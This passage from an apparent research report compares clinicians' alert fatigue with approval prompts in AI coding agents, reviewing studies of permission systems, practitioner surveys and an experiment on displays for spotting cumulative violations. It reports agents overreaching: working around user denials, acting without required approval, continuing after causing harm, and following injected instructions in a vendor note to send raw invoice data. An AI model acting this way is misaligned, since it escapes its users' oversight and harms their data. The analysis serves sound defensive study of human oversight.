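Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so the rate had little room to fall and the data provide only weak evidence about what lowers it. Acceptance was again lower when a higher share of alerts were repeats, but the association was not statistically significant after adjustment. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%. Ancker and colleagues suggest that physicians' greater training in pharmacology may partly explain the difference. Similarly, technically skilled browser users clicked through some warnings more often.

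To test for habituation, Ancker and colleagues tracked acceptance of six new reminders month by month. If clinicians were habituating, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65 showed this pattern, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. This is weak evidence against habituation, because six reminders is a small sample and each arrived among thousands of others, so clinicians may have been used to such reminders before the new ones appeared. By contrast, Ancker and colleagues cite a randomized study by Embi and Leonard in which clinicians' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

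Timing may also have kept acceptance low. The reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. Hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* typically reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared at that moment, and one explained that they open a chart with a very specific goal in mind.

### Two hospitals with different displays

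Another approach is tiering, in which alerts at different severity levels look different and require different responses. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals whose ordering systems used the same service to check for drug interactions. One hospital's system tiered its alerts, while the other's interrupted clinicians for every alert. The study covered a year of logs starting in February 2004, with 31,876 alerts at the hospital with tiering and 39,474 at the one without.

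Paterno's 2006 study describes how severity levels work and how common each one was in outpatient clinics at Partners, which had adopted tiering in 2001.

| Level | What the clinician saw | What she had to do | Share of alerts in the clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, life-threatening | An alert whose "Continue New Order" button stayed inactive until she agreed to stop the existing drug | Give up one of the two drugs | 0.4% |
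| 2, less dangerous | An alert that she could override | Give up one drug, or pick or type a reason for keeping both | 22.7% |
| 3, least dangerous | Information on the prescribing screen | Nothing | 76.9% |

Levels 1 and 2 were active warnings, in the terms used for browser warnings, and Level 3 was passive. Because of the tiering, the 16,603 alerts in these clinics caused only 3,843 interruptions. Just 73 alerts, about one in 227, were at Level 1.

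In the hospital comparison, clinicians complied with 100% of the most severe alerts where the display was tiered and 34% where it was not. For moderately severe alerts, they complied with 29% and 10%, respectively.

Level 1 alerts were hard stops, so a clinician could not prescribe both drugs whether or not she had read the alert. The 100% acceptance rate therefore does not measure attention. A slide on the results, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, labels the two figures "hard stop" and "not a hard stop".

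The 34% acceptance rate is more informative. At the hospital without tiering, clinicians overrode two-thirds of the most severe alerts, although each one interrupted them. But they accepted these alerts more than three times as often as the moderate ones. They were distinguishing between levels of danger even though the alerts were all displayed the same way, either because they read some of them or because they already knew the most dangerous drug pairs.

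A hard stop can't explain the gap for moderate alerts, since clinicians at both hospitals could override those. The slide attributes the gap to less alert fatigue at the tiered hospital, which had fewer interruptive alerts. That is plausible, but tiering also changed what the alerts looked like and what clinicians had to do.

The comparison also included only one hospital of each kind. With 71,350 alerts, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could reflect other differences between the hospitals, such as their patients, their specialties or how seriously senior doctors took the alerts. Following one hospital as it switched to tiered alerts would have removed some of these differences. Higher compliance is also not necessarily better care, because some of it may come from clinicians giving up useful drugs for no good reason.

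Comparing alerts of similar severity avoids a problem with studies that simply remove alerts, where the override rate can fall even if users are no more attentive. Ancker and colleagues cite work by Simpao and colleagues at a children's hospital, where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose the hospital had removed half of its alerts, and pharmacists had always overridden the ones it removed. Of every 100 original alerts, 50 would remain, including all seven that pharmacists used to accept. The override rate would drop to 86% with no change in attention. A chart review by Miller and colleagues, also cited by Ancker and colleagues, comes closer to measuring attention because experts judged which overrides were inappropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived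 at the same time.

Recent reviews give more reason for caution about studies without randomization. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, an October 2025 systematic review of prescribing alerts in general, found a benefit for prescribing in 8 of 13 randomized trials (62%), compared with 50 of 56 before-and-after or time-series studies (89%). One trial ended early because of unintended consequences. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 narrative review, cites single-site studies showing that tiering alerts by severity is feasible, which is a much weaker claim than that it prevents harm.

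### When every request looks the same

An agent tool that shows the same approval box for a test run and a database reset resembles the hospital that did not tier its alerts by severity. The hospital comparison suggests that users of such a tool will approve many severe requests, even if they take more care with them than with routine ones. It supports blocking the few actions that are never acceptable, and gives some support for interrupting less often for the rest. It provides no separate evidence for changing only the colour or the label.

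The highest severity level also has to stay rare. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* cites a study by Edrees and colleagues in which clinicians overrode 87.3% of alerts at the highest severity. More than half of the alerts concerned ondansetron, a common anti-nausea drug, combined with other drugs that can also disturb heart rhythm, and clinicians overrode 96.5% of those. The severe label apparently had little effect once the alerts had become routine.

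Sorting requests badly could be worse than not sorting them. Let *m* be the share of dangerous requests that the tool wrongly places in a level that doesn't interrupt, so that all of them go ahead. Let $u_1$ be the share that the user approves among the dangerous requests she still sees. The share of all dangerous requests that go ahead is then

$m + (1-m)u_1$.

Tiering helps only if this is smaller than $u_0$, the share of dangers that users approve when every request looks the same. If the tool blocks every danger it recognizes, then $u_1=0$ and the condition is $m<u_0$. In that case, users who miss two-thirds of dangers would be safer even with a tool that misplaced half of them, but users who miss only 10% would need a tool that misplaced fewer than 10%.

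A committee at Partners assigned the severity levels in advance, one drug pair at a time. That works because a pair such as sildenafil and a nitrate is dangerous for practically any patient. But the danger of Mira's `npm run db:reset` depends on the machine it runs on, so a tool would have to find out which database the script will reset before it could choose the right level.

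## Approval prompts in coding agents

When a coding agent asks to run `npm run db:reset`, its prompt usually shows the command but not which database it will reset, so the user has to work that out. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 widely used agent systems, using documentation and other public material as of April 2026. Fifteen require the user's approval for at least some actions.

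### What the prompts show

Approval prompts vary in how much information they give the user. ChatGPT Actions, which let ChatGPT call outside services, ask the user to allow an action without giving any context. Claude Code shows the text of the command. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, also explains the risk when it requests wider permissions. For file edits, Claude Code shows a diff. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, shows a plan before it starts and the code changes when it has finished.

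The least common requests get the most informative displays. According to Wang and colleagues, most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. This is a judgement about how the systems work rather than a count of the prompts users received. A raw command has the advantage over a summary of showing exactly what will run. In Mira's prompt, the command was accurate but the description, "Reset the test database", was wrong.

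The number of prompts also depends on the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the default rules that six coding agents apply to their built-in file tools.

| Agent | Changing a file in the project | Using a file outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, blocks writing |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks |
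| Gemini CLI | Asks | Blocks |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Blocks |

Separate filters compare the text of each shell command with a list of patterns. Claude Code comes with about 150 of these patterns, OpenCode with 10 and Cursor with none. The same task may therefore produce very different numbers of prompts in different agents.

### Once, for the session, or always

Some prompts offer only "allow" and "deny". More often, according to Wang and colleagues, the user can also save the answer for the rest of the session or permanently, as in Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Manus. More rarely, the user can edit an action before approving it, as in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, or attach comments to a plan, as in Devin.

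A saved approval can cover much more than the request that prompted it. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, showed after a user asked it to replace one word in a file outside the project. Codex asked for permission to run a shell script that checked whether the file existed, used `sed -i`, which edits files in place, to replace the word, and searched for the result. The user chose the answer that allowed the script and told Codex not to ask again about `sed -i`. Codex matches saved rules against the start of a command, so this answer presumably also covers later `sed -i` edits to other files.

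Permissions also tend to grow. Wang and colleagues found that most systems let users widen an agent's permissions during a session but not narrow them, and few show how much the permissions have widened. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to revoke folder access they had granted. A new session started without the permission, but a reopened session still had it.

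A tool may not show an approval prompt even when the user has set it to do so. Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" for creating e-mail drafts in the Claude chatbot, but Claude created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. A user who relies on that setting could reasonably assume that nothing needed her approval when no prompt appeared.

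### How a short command hides its effect

Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most were issues users had filed on GitHub. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, such as a wiped drive, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had caused damage. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

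Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, where an action went ahead without a prompt, and 31 involved prompts that told the user too little. These add up to 111, so at least six reports involved both. Model mistakes contributed to 168 reports and failures of the surrounding software to 218, and some reports had more than one of these three causes.

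One of the uninformative prompts asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`. The request looks routine because Python developers have long used files with this name to install software. The command runs whatever code the file contains, but the prompt showed only the file's name, so users could not tell from the prompt what they would be approving.

The harmful code can also be in a package that the program depends on. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, the usual command for building a program in the language Rust. If an attacker has tampered with one of the program's packages, Cargo runs that package's build script, which reads the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and changes her command-line settings. The approval prompt shows `cargo build`, just as it would if the package were safe. Similarly, the words `npm run db:reset` in Mira's case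 don't show what the command will do.

When an approval prompt shows only a command, reading it more slowly would not help unless the user also opened the files that the command runs. Filters that check only the command have the same weakness. For example, a rule that blocks the deletion command `rm` does not stop a Python script that deletes files with `os.remove`.

Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the disk that prompts the user about the file access itself. In the `cargo build` example, the user would see a request to read `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, which holds her SSH key. YoloFS also holds back changes to files until she has reviewed them. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and interrupted the user less.

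The researchers conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. Their counts are consistent with this, but they include only reported cases, and people rarely report a prompt that worked. The counts also don't measure inattention, because neither includes users who clicked past a clear prompt. One covers automatic approval, where there was no prompt to overlook, and the other covers uninformative prompts, where the text gave users little to notice.

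The agent's own messages often did not help afterwards. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it continued as if nothing had gone wrong.

### What a 93% acceptance rate can mean

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured this or break the figure down by user or type of request. Elsewhere, the company says that users reject 3% of individual requests. The two figures don't add up to 100%. They may cover different periods, or users may leave some prompts unanswered, for instance by interrupting the agent.

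Anthropic links the figure to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It makes this link in a post about auto mode, which is meant to replace these prompts, so the figure also serves as an argument for the product. There are at least two other explanations. Most requests may be harmless, in which case approving them is correct, or users may know they should read the prompts but be working to a deadline.

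The approval rate doesn't show whether users catch dangerous requests. Such requests are probably rare, so the rate would be about the same whether users caught all of them or none. It does show that some users don't approve every request, but the average could combine very different users. If 70% of the prompts went to people who approve every request, the remaining users would be approving only about 77% of theirs.

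The three explanations make different predictions about requests that ought to be denied:

| Explanation | Dangerous requests that researchers plant | After many similar prompts | With the deadline removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most requests are harmless, and users read them | Users deny most | Little change | Little change |
| Users have stopped reading | Users approve most | Users approve more | Little change |
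| Users are short of time | Users approve most | Little change if the pressure stays the same | Users deny more |

More than one explanation may be true, even for the same person on the same day. To separate them, researchers would need to plant dangerous requests at different points in a session and assign deadlines at random. Users may also read a dangerous request and misjudge it, so researchers would need to ask them what the last prompt contained, as Bravo-Lillo and colleagues did with the fake publisher's name. Logs of ordinary use could also show how long each command was and how long the user took to answer.

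Anthropic has some evidence that people catch dangerous requests. To test auto mode, it collected 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Some were included because the employee denied them at the prompt, and others because someone flagged them later. The set doesn't show how often people catch such requests, since Anthropic selected the cases and nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

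*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment that included requests users should have refused. According to the summary by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached. The harmlessness of ordinary requests can't explain those approvals. However, the participants had no professional software background, so some may have read the prompts without recognizing the overreach.

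### What practitioners say they do

Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. All the results are self-reported. The researchers recruited volunteers through their own contacts, social media and online communities, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented.

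Respondents could choose more than one answer about how they deal with requests.

| What respondents said they do | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

In answer to another question, 70.1% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, which seems inconsistent with the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully. Some people may count a quick look at the file name as close attention. People also tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share of careful readers may be lower than either figure.

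#### When they look more closely

The practitioners decide whether to grant permission mostly by the kind of action, its scope and whether it fits the task. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82.2% were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment. 69.2% were less willing to let the agent delete files, and 67.3% were less willing when a request didn't match the task. Most would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrator rights (56.1%).

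Respondents also said they read more closely when a request looks risky or surprising. Of them, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others, and 63.6% said they do so for unexpected requests. Some said they pay more attention at work than on personal projects.

This is a sensible way to use limited attention, and the hospital clinicians did something similar when they accepted more of the severe alerts even when all alerts looked alike. But it depends on recognizing the risk at a glance. A developer who slows down for `rm` may not slow down for `python3 setup.py`, and in Mira's session a database reset would have seemed like part of repairing the tests.

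#### How they use the agent's displayed reasoning

Of the 115 respondents, 67.0% said they check the agent's reasoning, logs or record of actions to understand what it did. Among the 107 who answered the permission questions, 42.1% said they sometimes cut these checks short or skip them because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee felt that following the reasoning too closely turned them from a user of the AI into its maintainer. Another had seen the reasoning disappear once the final answer arrived.

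So even users who value the trace may not have read it by the time a prompt appears. If a warning is only in the trace, like the sentence about missing test settings in Mira's session, some users will read it only later, when they are trying to find out what went wrong.

#### Why they click through

Repetition was one reason. A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. This sounds like habituation, though the interviewee could also have judged that the requests were safe.

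Other interviewees described the number of prompts or the interruption. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver, and one said that with three hours left before a deadline, they read nothing, then tested the result and shipped it.

The interviews therefore give some support to each explanation of the 93%. They don't show how much each contributes, and people may not know why they clicked. Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a tool that learns from them could automate approvals that the user gave out of fatigue.

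Denials can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee thought it had found a way around the refusals. An agent may legitimately try another method when a user denies one, but this interviewee could not tell whether the new method respected the limit. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between rejecting a single action and ruling out a whole approach.

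### Permissions with a limited scope

Users can save an approval just to make the prompts stop. In a pre-screening survey reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), 3 of 16 people said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. These answers are self-reported and come from a small group recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn.

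The study examined tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Choosing "Always Allow" for one of these tools usually approves every later call to it, whatever the arguments. For example, if a user chooses it when the agent asks to send a financial report to a colleague, the agent can later send any file to anyone without a prompt.

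Li and colleagues built a program called ConLeash that offers narrower choices. In the e-mail example, the user can limit which files the agent may attach and who may receive them. ConLeash describes each tool call by four properties:

$\varphi = \langle l_i, l_o, \tau, E \rangle$

Here $l_i$ is where the data comes from, $l_o$ is where it goes, $\tau$ is how sensitive it is and $E$ is what the call does, such as reading or deleting. When the user approves a boundary $\varphi'$, later calls that stay within it on all four properties run without a prompt. A call that exceeds it on any property triggers a new prompt. For example, permission to search a sales folder doesn't let the agent search the user's whole home directory.

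The 16 participants each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with an ordinary prompt that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". Four of the six tasks included a request that went beyond an earlier permission. Participants chose a scoped "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their logged decisions with ConLeash, and the unlimited version in 13.3% of those with the ordinary prompt. ConLeash let 41.9% of tool calls through because they fell within a boundary the participant had already approved.

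The 13.3% share of decisions that were "Always Allow" seems low for a group in which 13 of 16 said they used the option to dismiss prompts. Participants may have been more careful than usual because they were in a study. The measure also makes "Always Allow" look rare, because each use removes later prompts from the count. For example, a user might allow an agent's first six calls to a tool one at a time, then choose "Always Allow" on the seventh. If the agent calls the tool 20 times, that choice is one of seven decisions (14%) but covers 14 of the 20 calls.

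Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash. Participants' median rating of confidence in the scope of their permissions was 5 out of 5 with ConLeash, compared with 3 for the ordinary prompt. ConLeash's developers collected these self-reported ratings. A preference for scoped permissions also does not show that participants noticed more of the requests that went too far. ConLeash gives users another chance to stop such a request, but they still have to read the prompt.

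Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, with 1,435 tool calls. They identified 291 calls that crossed a boundary, such as when an agent working on one project deleted a folder in another. If the developers had chosen "Always Allow" for each tool at the start, none of these calls would have brought up a prompt. ConLeash detected 278 of them. Crossing a boundary isn't always dangerous, since an agent may have a good reason to open a second project. But sessions averaged about six crossings and 29 tool calls, so a user who was asked only about crossings could give each prompt more attention than one who was asked about every call.

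ConLeash uses a language model to classify each call, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model's errors can lead to missed or needless prompts.

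## An experiment with four versions of the approval prompt

A user can read every word of an accurate approval prompt and still not learn that the request breaks her own instructions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. An agent is checking a company's supplier invoices against its records, and its user has said that the outside auditor may receive "summary totals only". Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has hidden instructions. It follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the sending tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The request is forbidden only because the agent earlier put the raw invoice rows into the file.

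Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognize only by relating the request to earlier events. A local violation is evident from the request itself, for example when the recipient is someone the user has ruled out. A prompt that highlights the recipient can expose a local violation, but it would not help with the invoices.

### Violations that no single step contains

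These violations can happen without an attacker. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and no more than $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, each within the first limit, for a total of $270. A person who approved them one at a time, from prompts that showed only the price, would exceed the daily limit without misreading anything.

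The other examples come from commercial insurance. In one, an account with more than $250,000 of losses over five years must go to a manager. The first document lists $210,000, so the account passes the check. A later document adds $75,000, but nothing repeats the check. In another, software must escalate any account with three or more significant exceptions to the insurer's guidelines. The account starts with four. One component resolves a mismatched address, a second removes a duplicate loss, and a third dismisses a discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter. Each step is defensible, but only one exception is left when the account reaches the check.

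Kurady and colleagues argue that more accurate checks on single steps cannot catch such violations, because no single step contains the evidence. A person who sees one request at a time cannot catch them either, for the same reason. Running the check last would fix the example with the late document, but a process with several limits may have no point at which every total is final. The argument is conceptual and comes largely from people at a vendor, so it doesn't show how often these violations occur.

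### The four displays

Hossain and colleagues designed a display for cumulative violations, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, and compared it with three others. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media communities and assigned 20 to each display. After two practice rounds, each participant approved or denied 12 requests, six harmless and six malicious, for 960 decisions in all. The scenarios involved e-mail and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

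- **Short description:** a conventional prompt that briefly describes the action.
- **Exact arguments:** the same prompt with the tool call's exact arguments.
- **Chronological log:** the arguments, the user's original restriction, and a full list of events in time order.
- **Ledger:** the same facts as the log, arranged around the consequence of the request.

In the invoice example, the ledger shows the restriction at the top, in the user's words. Below it, the file's history appears next to the tool, file and recipient of the pending transfer. Directly above the buttons, the ledger displays a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent would now send it to the auditor. The ledger highlights the two events this statement is based on, and the reviewer can open them. It does not label the transfer a violation, so she still has to compare it with the restriction.

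The log also records that the agent selected raw rows, but the reviewer has to find that entry and connect it to the attachment herself. The two displays contain the same facts, so comparing them tests the effect of arranging those facts differently.

### What the participants approved

Each approval rate in the table comes from 120 decisions. The workload score comes from the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which a higher score means more demanding work.

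| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time | Workload | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 | 57.1% |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 | 67.9% |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 | 76.7% |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 | 81.7% |

The unsafe approval rate fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first display to the last. Giving people more information accounted for 22.5 points of that drop, and rearranging the information accounted for the other 8.3.

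The log added the original restriction and the history together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The restriction may account for much of the improvement, because the first two displays didn't include it. Someone supervising her own agent would have written the restriction herself and might remember it, so the first two displays might do somewhat better in real use than they did here.

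The decision times suggest that participants were reading the prompts. Even with the short description, the median was 16.3 seconds, whereas many Chrome users clicked through a security warning in under two seconds. Participants who saw the short description still approved more than half of the unsafe requests, so their mistakes probably had more to do with missing information than with habituation. Arranging the facts better may not help a user who doesn't read them, such as Mira, who approved a request after 1.4 seconds.

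Reading the ledger also takes time. At 33.2 seconds each, forty prompts would take Mira about 22 minutes of her hour, compared with 11 minutes for the short description. The ledger was slightly faster than the log but almost as demanding. Arranging the facts apparently made them easier to connect, but participants still had to read them.

Clearer displays of the agent's actions didn't make people falsely confident in this experiment, though an earlier one cited by Hossain and colleagues found that they can. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and actual correctness, so lower is better. It fell from 0.210 with the short description to 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the ledger.

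### Better judgement or more caution

Participants also approved fewer harmless requests with each successive display, so some of the fall in unsafe approvals could come from greater caution rather than better recognition of danger.

Tests of whether people can recognize phishing have had this problem. Anandpara, Dingman and colleagues (2007), in *Phishing IQ Tests Measure Fear, Not Ability*, gave 40 people questions from existing tests but varied the share of phishing pages from 25% to 100%. The number of pages that people marked as phishing did not correlate with the actual number.

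Signal detection theory separates the two effects. It assumes that each request makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree, and that she denies it if her suspicion exceeds a threshold. Unsafe requests arouse more suspicion on average, but some harmless requests arouse more than some unsafe ones, so any threshold leads to some mistakes. If she lowers the threshold, she denies more requests of both kinds. To deny more unsafe requests without denying more harmless ones, she has to get better at telling them apart.

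Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas for both quantities. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that people deny and *F* the share of harmless requests that they deny. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx1$. Then

$d' = z(H) - z(F)$

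$c = -\dfrac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$

The first measure, $d'$, is how far apart the two groups are in the reviewer's mind, in standard deviations. A reviewer with $d'=0$ cannot tell them apart. The second, $c$, is the decision criterion, the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups. She leans towards approval if $c$ is positive, towards denial if it is negative, and neither way if it is zero.

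Hossain and colleagues don't report *d′* or *c*, so the values below are this report's calculations from their pooled counts. With the ledger, for example, participants denied 91 of 120 unsafe requests and 17 of 120 harmless ones. The corresponding *z* values are 0.70 and −1.07, so *d′* is 1.77 and *c* is 0.19.

| Display | Unsafe requests denied | Harmless requests denied | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
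| Short description | 54 of 120 | 10 of 120 | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact arguments | 68 of 120 | 12 of 120 | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 81 of 120 | 15 of 120 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 91 of 120 | 17 of 120 | 1.77 | 0.19 |

With each step, participants were better at distinguishing unsafe requests from harmless ones and more inclined to deny requests, although on average they still leaned towards approval.

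If ledger users had denied only 12.5% of harmless requests, as log users did, then with a *d′* of 1.77 they would have approved about 27% of unsafe requests. They actually approved 24.2%, compared with 32.5% for log users. On this calculation, roughly two-thirds of the ledger's advantage over the log came without denying more harmless requests, and the rest came from extra caution.

The evidence for better discrimination is weaker than the steady rise in *d′* suggests. Even if every decision were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about −0.35 to 0.69 for the difference of 0.17 between the log and the ledger, and about −0.02 to 1.06 for the difference of 0.52 between the short description and the ledger. The real intervals are probably wider because each person made 12 decisions. The fall in unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 24.2% is too large to attribute to chance, but how much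 of it came from better judgement is less certain.

Pooling the counts can also distort *d′*. Stanislaw and Todorov advise combining people's data only if they have similar biases and similar ability. If two reviewers both had a *d′* of 2, but one had no bias and the other was biased towards approval ($c=1$), their pooled data would give a *d′* of only about 1.78. If the ledger only made participants more similarly cautious, the pooled *d′* could therefore rise without anyone's judgement improving. The formulas also assume that suspicion varies equally within the two groups, which cannot be tested using approve-or-deny answers alone.

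The distinction affects what a designer should try next. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This usually happens because their bias changes, not because they become less able to detect faults, and a remedy for one problem would not fix the other. In an agent tool, telling users to be more careful might shift their criterion, but it would give them no new information about what is in `report.csv`.

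### How much the comparison can support

The main comparison is between the log and the ledger, because they contain the same facts. Hossain and colleagues adjusted this comparison for differences between participants and scenarios, and for task type, workflow length and request order. They report 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true difference under their model.

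| Measure | Ledger compared with log | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | −7.9 points | −19.7 to 3.8 |
| Harmless requests approved | −1.7 points | −10.9 to 7.5 |
| Comprehension | +5.1 points | −4.1 to 14.8 |
| Decision time | −5.44 s | −11.02 to −0.11 |

Only the interval for time, which the researchers calculated by a different method, excludes zero, and it barely does. The ledger might reduce unsafe approvals by almost 20 points or increase them slightly. It might also reduce harmless approvals by more than 10 points, and the researchers say they cannot rule out a drop of more than five.

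The raw difference is also small. Of six unsafe requests, the average participant approved 1.95 with the log and 1.45 with the ledger, a gap of ten decisions in total. Two careless people who happened to be in the log group could have produced most of that gap, and the researchers don't say whether they assigned participants to displays at random. They also did not preregister the analysis by publishing a plan for it before collecting the data, and they describe the results as exploratory.

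The participants were unpaid and had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than users with their own files to protect. But they may also have been more careful, because they had volunteered to judge requests and had no other work to finish.

The share of malicious requests probably matters more. Half of the requests in the experiment were malicious, so participants had good reason to stay suspicious. In ordinary work, such requests are rare, so users are likely to lean further towards approval. If they denied only 3% of harmless requests (about the rate at which Claude Code users reject requests of any kind) and *d′* stayed at 1.77, they would approve about 54% of unsafe requests even with the ledger.

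The experiment also can't show what happens after weeks of use, because participants made only 12 decisions in 20 minutes. The ledger's consequence statement always appears in the same place, and users could learn to skip it as they do other repeated text. The earlier experiment with a simulated day of agent actions was just as limited in length. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, its participants supervised 18 actions in about 15 minutes. However, a continuous day is closer to how users encounter requests than a set of separate scenarios is.

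### Where the ledger did not help

The ledger's advantage varied between types of violation. The categories in the table overlap, since a workflow can be both long and cumulative.

| Unsafe requests | Approved with log | Approved with ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Local violations | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Cumulative violations | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Workflows of 12 steps | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Violations that depend on a link across several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

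In the last category, the ledger made no difference. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to convey a chain that passes through several files. If an agent copies customer data into a spreadsheet, draws a chart from the spreadsheet and pastes the chart into a presentation, a statement that the presentation contains customer data leaves out how the data got there. They propose showing such a chain as a small diagram or step by step.

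The results fit this explanation only loosely. Ledger users approved 23% of these requests, close to their average of 24.2%, so they didn't find them especially hard. Log users did better on these requests than on others, approving 23% compared with 36%, even though long chains should be hardest to follow in a log. With only 30 decisions per display, the pattern may be due to chance, and the experiment doesn't show whether the ledger has a particular weakness here.

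People with the ledger approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations even though a correct statement of the consequence appeared above the buttons. Some may have skipped it, and others may have read it without seeing that it conflicted with the restriction. To see the conflict in the statement about the invoices, the reviewer has to understand that the file contains the raw invoice rows themselves, since a proper file of totals also comes from those rows.

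### When the summary is wrong

Every consequence statement in the experiment was correct, so participants never lost anything by trusting one. In real use, a monitor has to infer the consequence and can get it wrong. Hossain and colleagues call the summary "a new point of trust" and warn that a confident but incorrect one could cause people to stop checking. As a safeguard, they link each statement to the events behind it, but they don't report how often participants opened those events.

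Research on other AI tools gives reason for concern. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened species, about 30% of which were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. The paragraphs and the explanations both made checking faster. People with the paragraphs judged about as accurately as those with the full article, but people with the explanations were less likely to detect errors.

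The explanations were a hard test because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The ledger's monitor builds its statements from recorded events rather than the agent's account, so it is less likely to produce a persuasive false explanation. But a reviewer who reads only the statement is no better protected from an error in it than readers of those explanations were.

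Some users will probably approve requests without checking them. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for literature reviews, 22 of 63 participants (34.9%) said after brief use that they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. This is only indirect evidence about approval prompts, because participants reported what they would do and were judging research summaries rather than requests to send a file.

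#### How often the monitor is wrong

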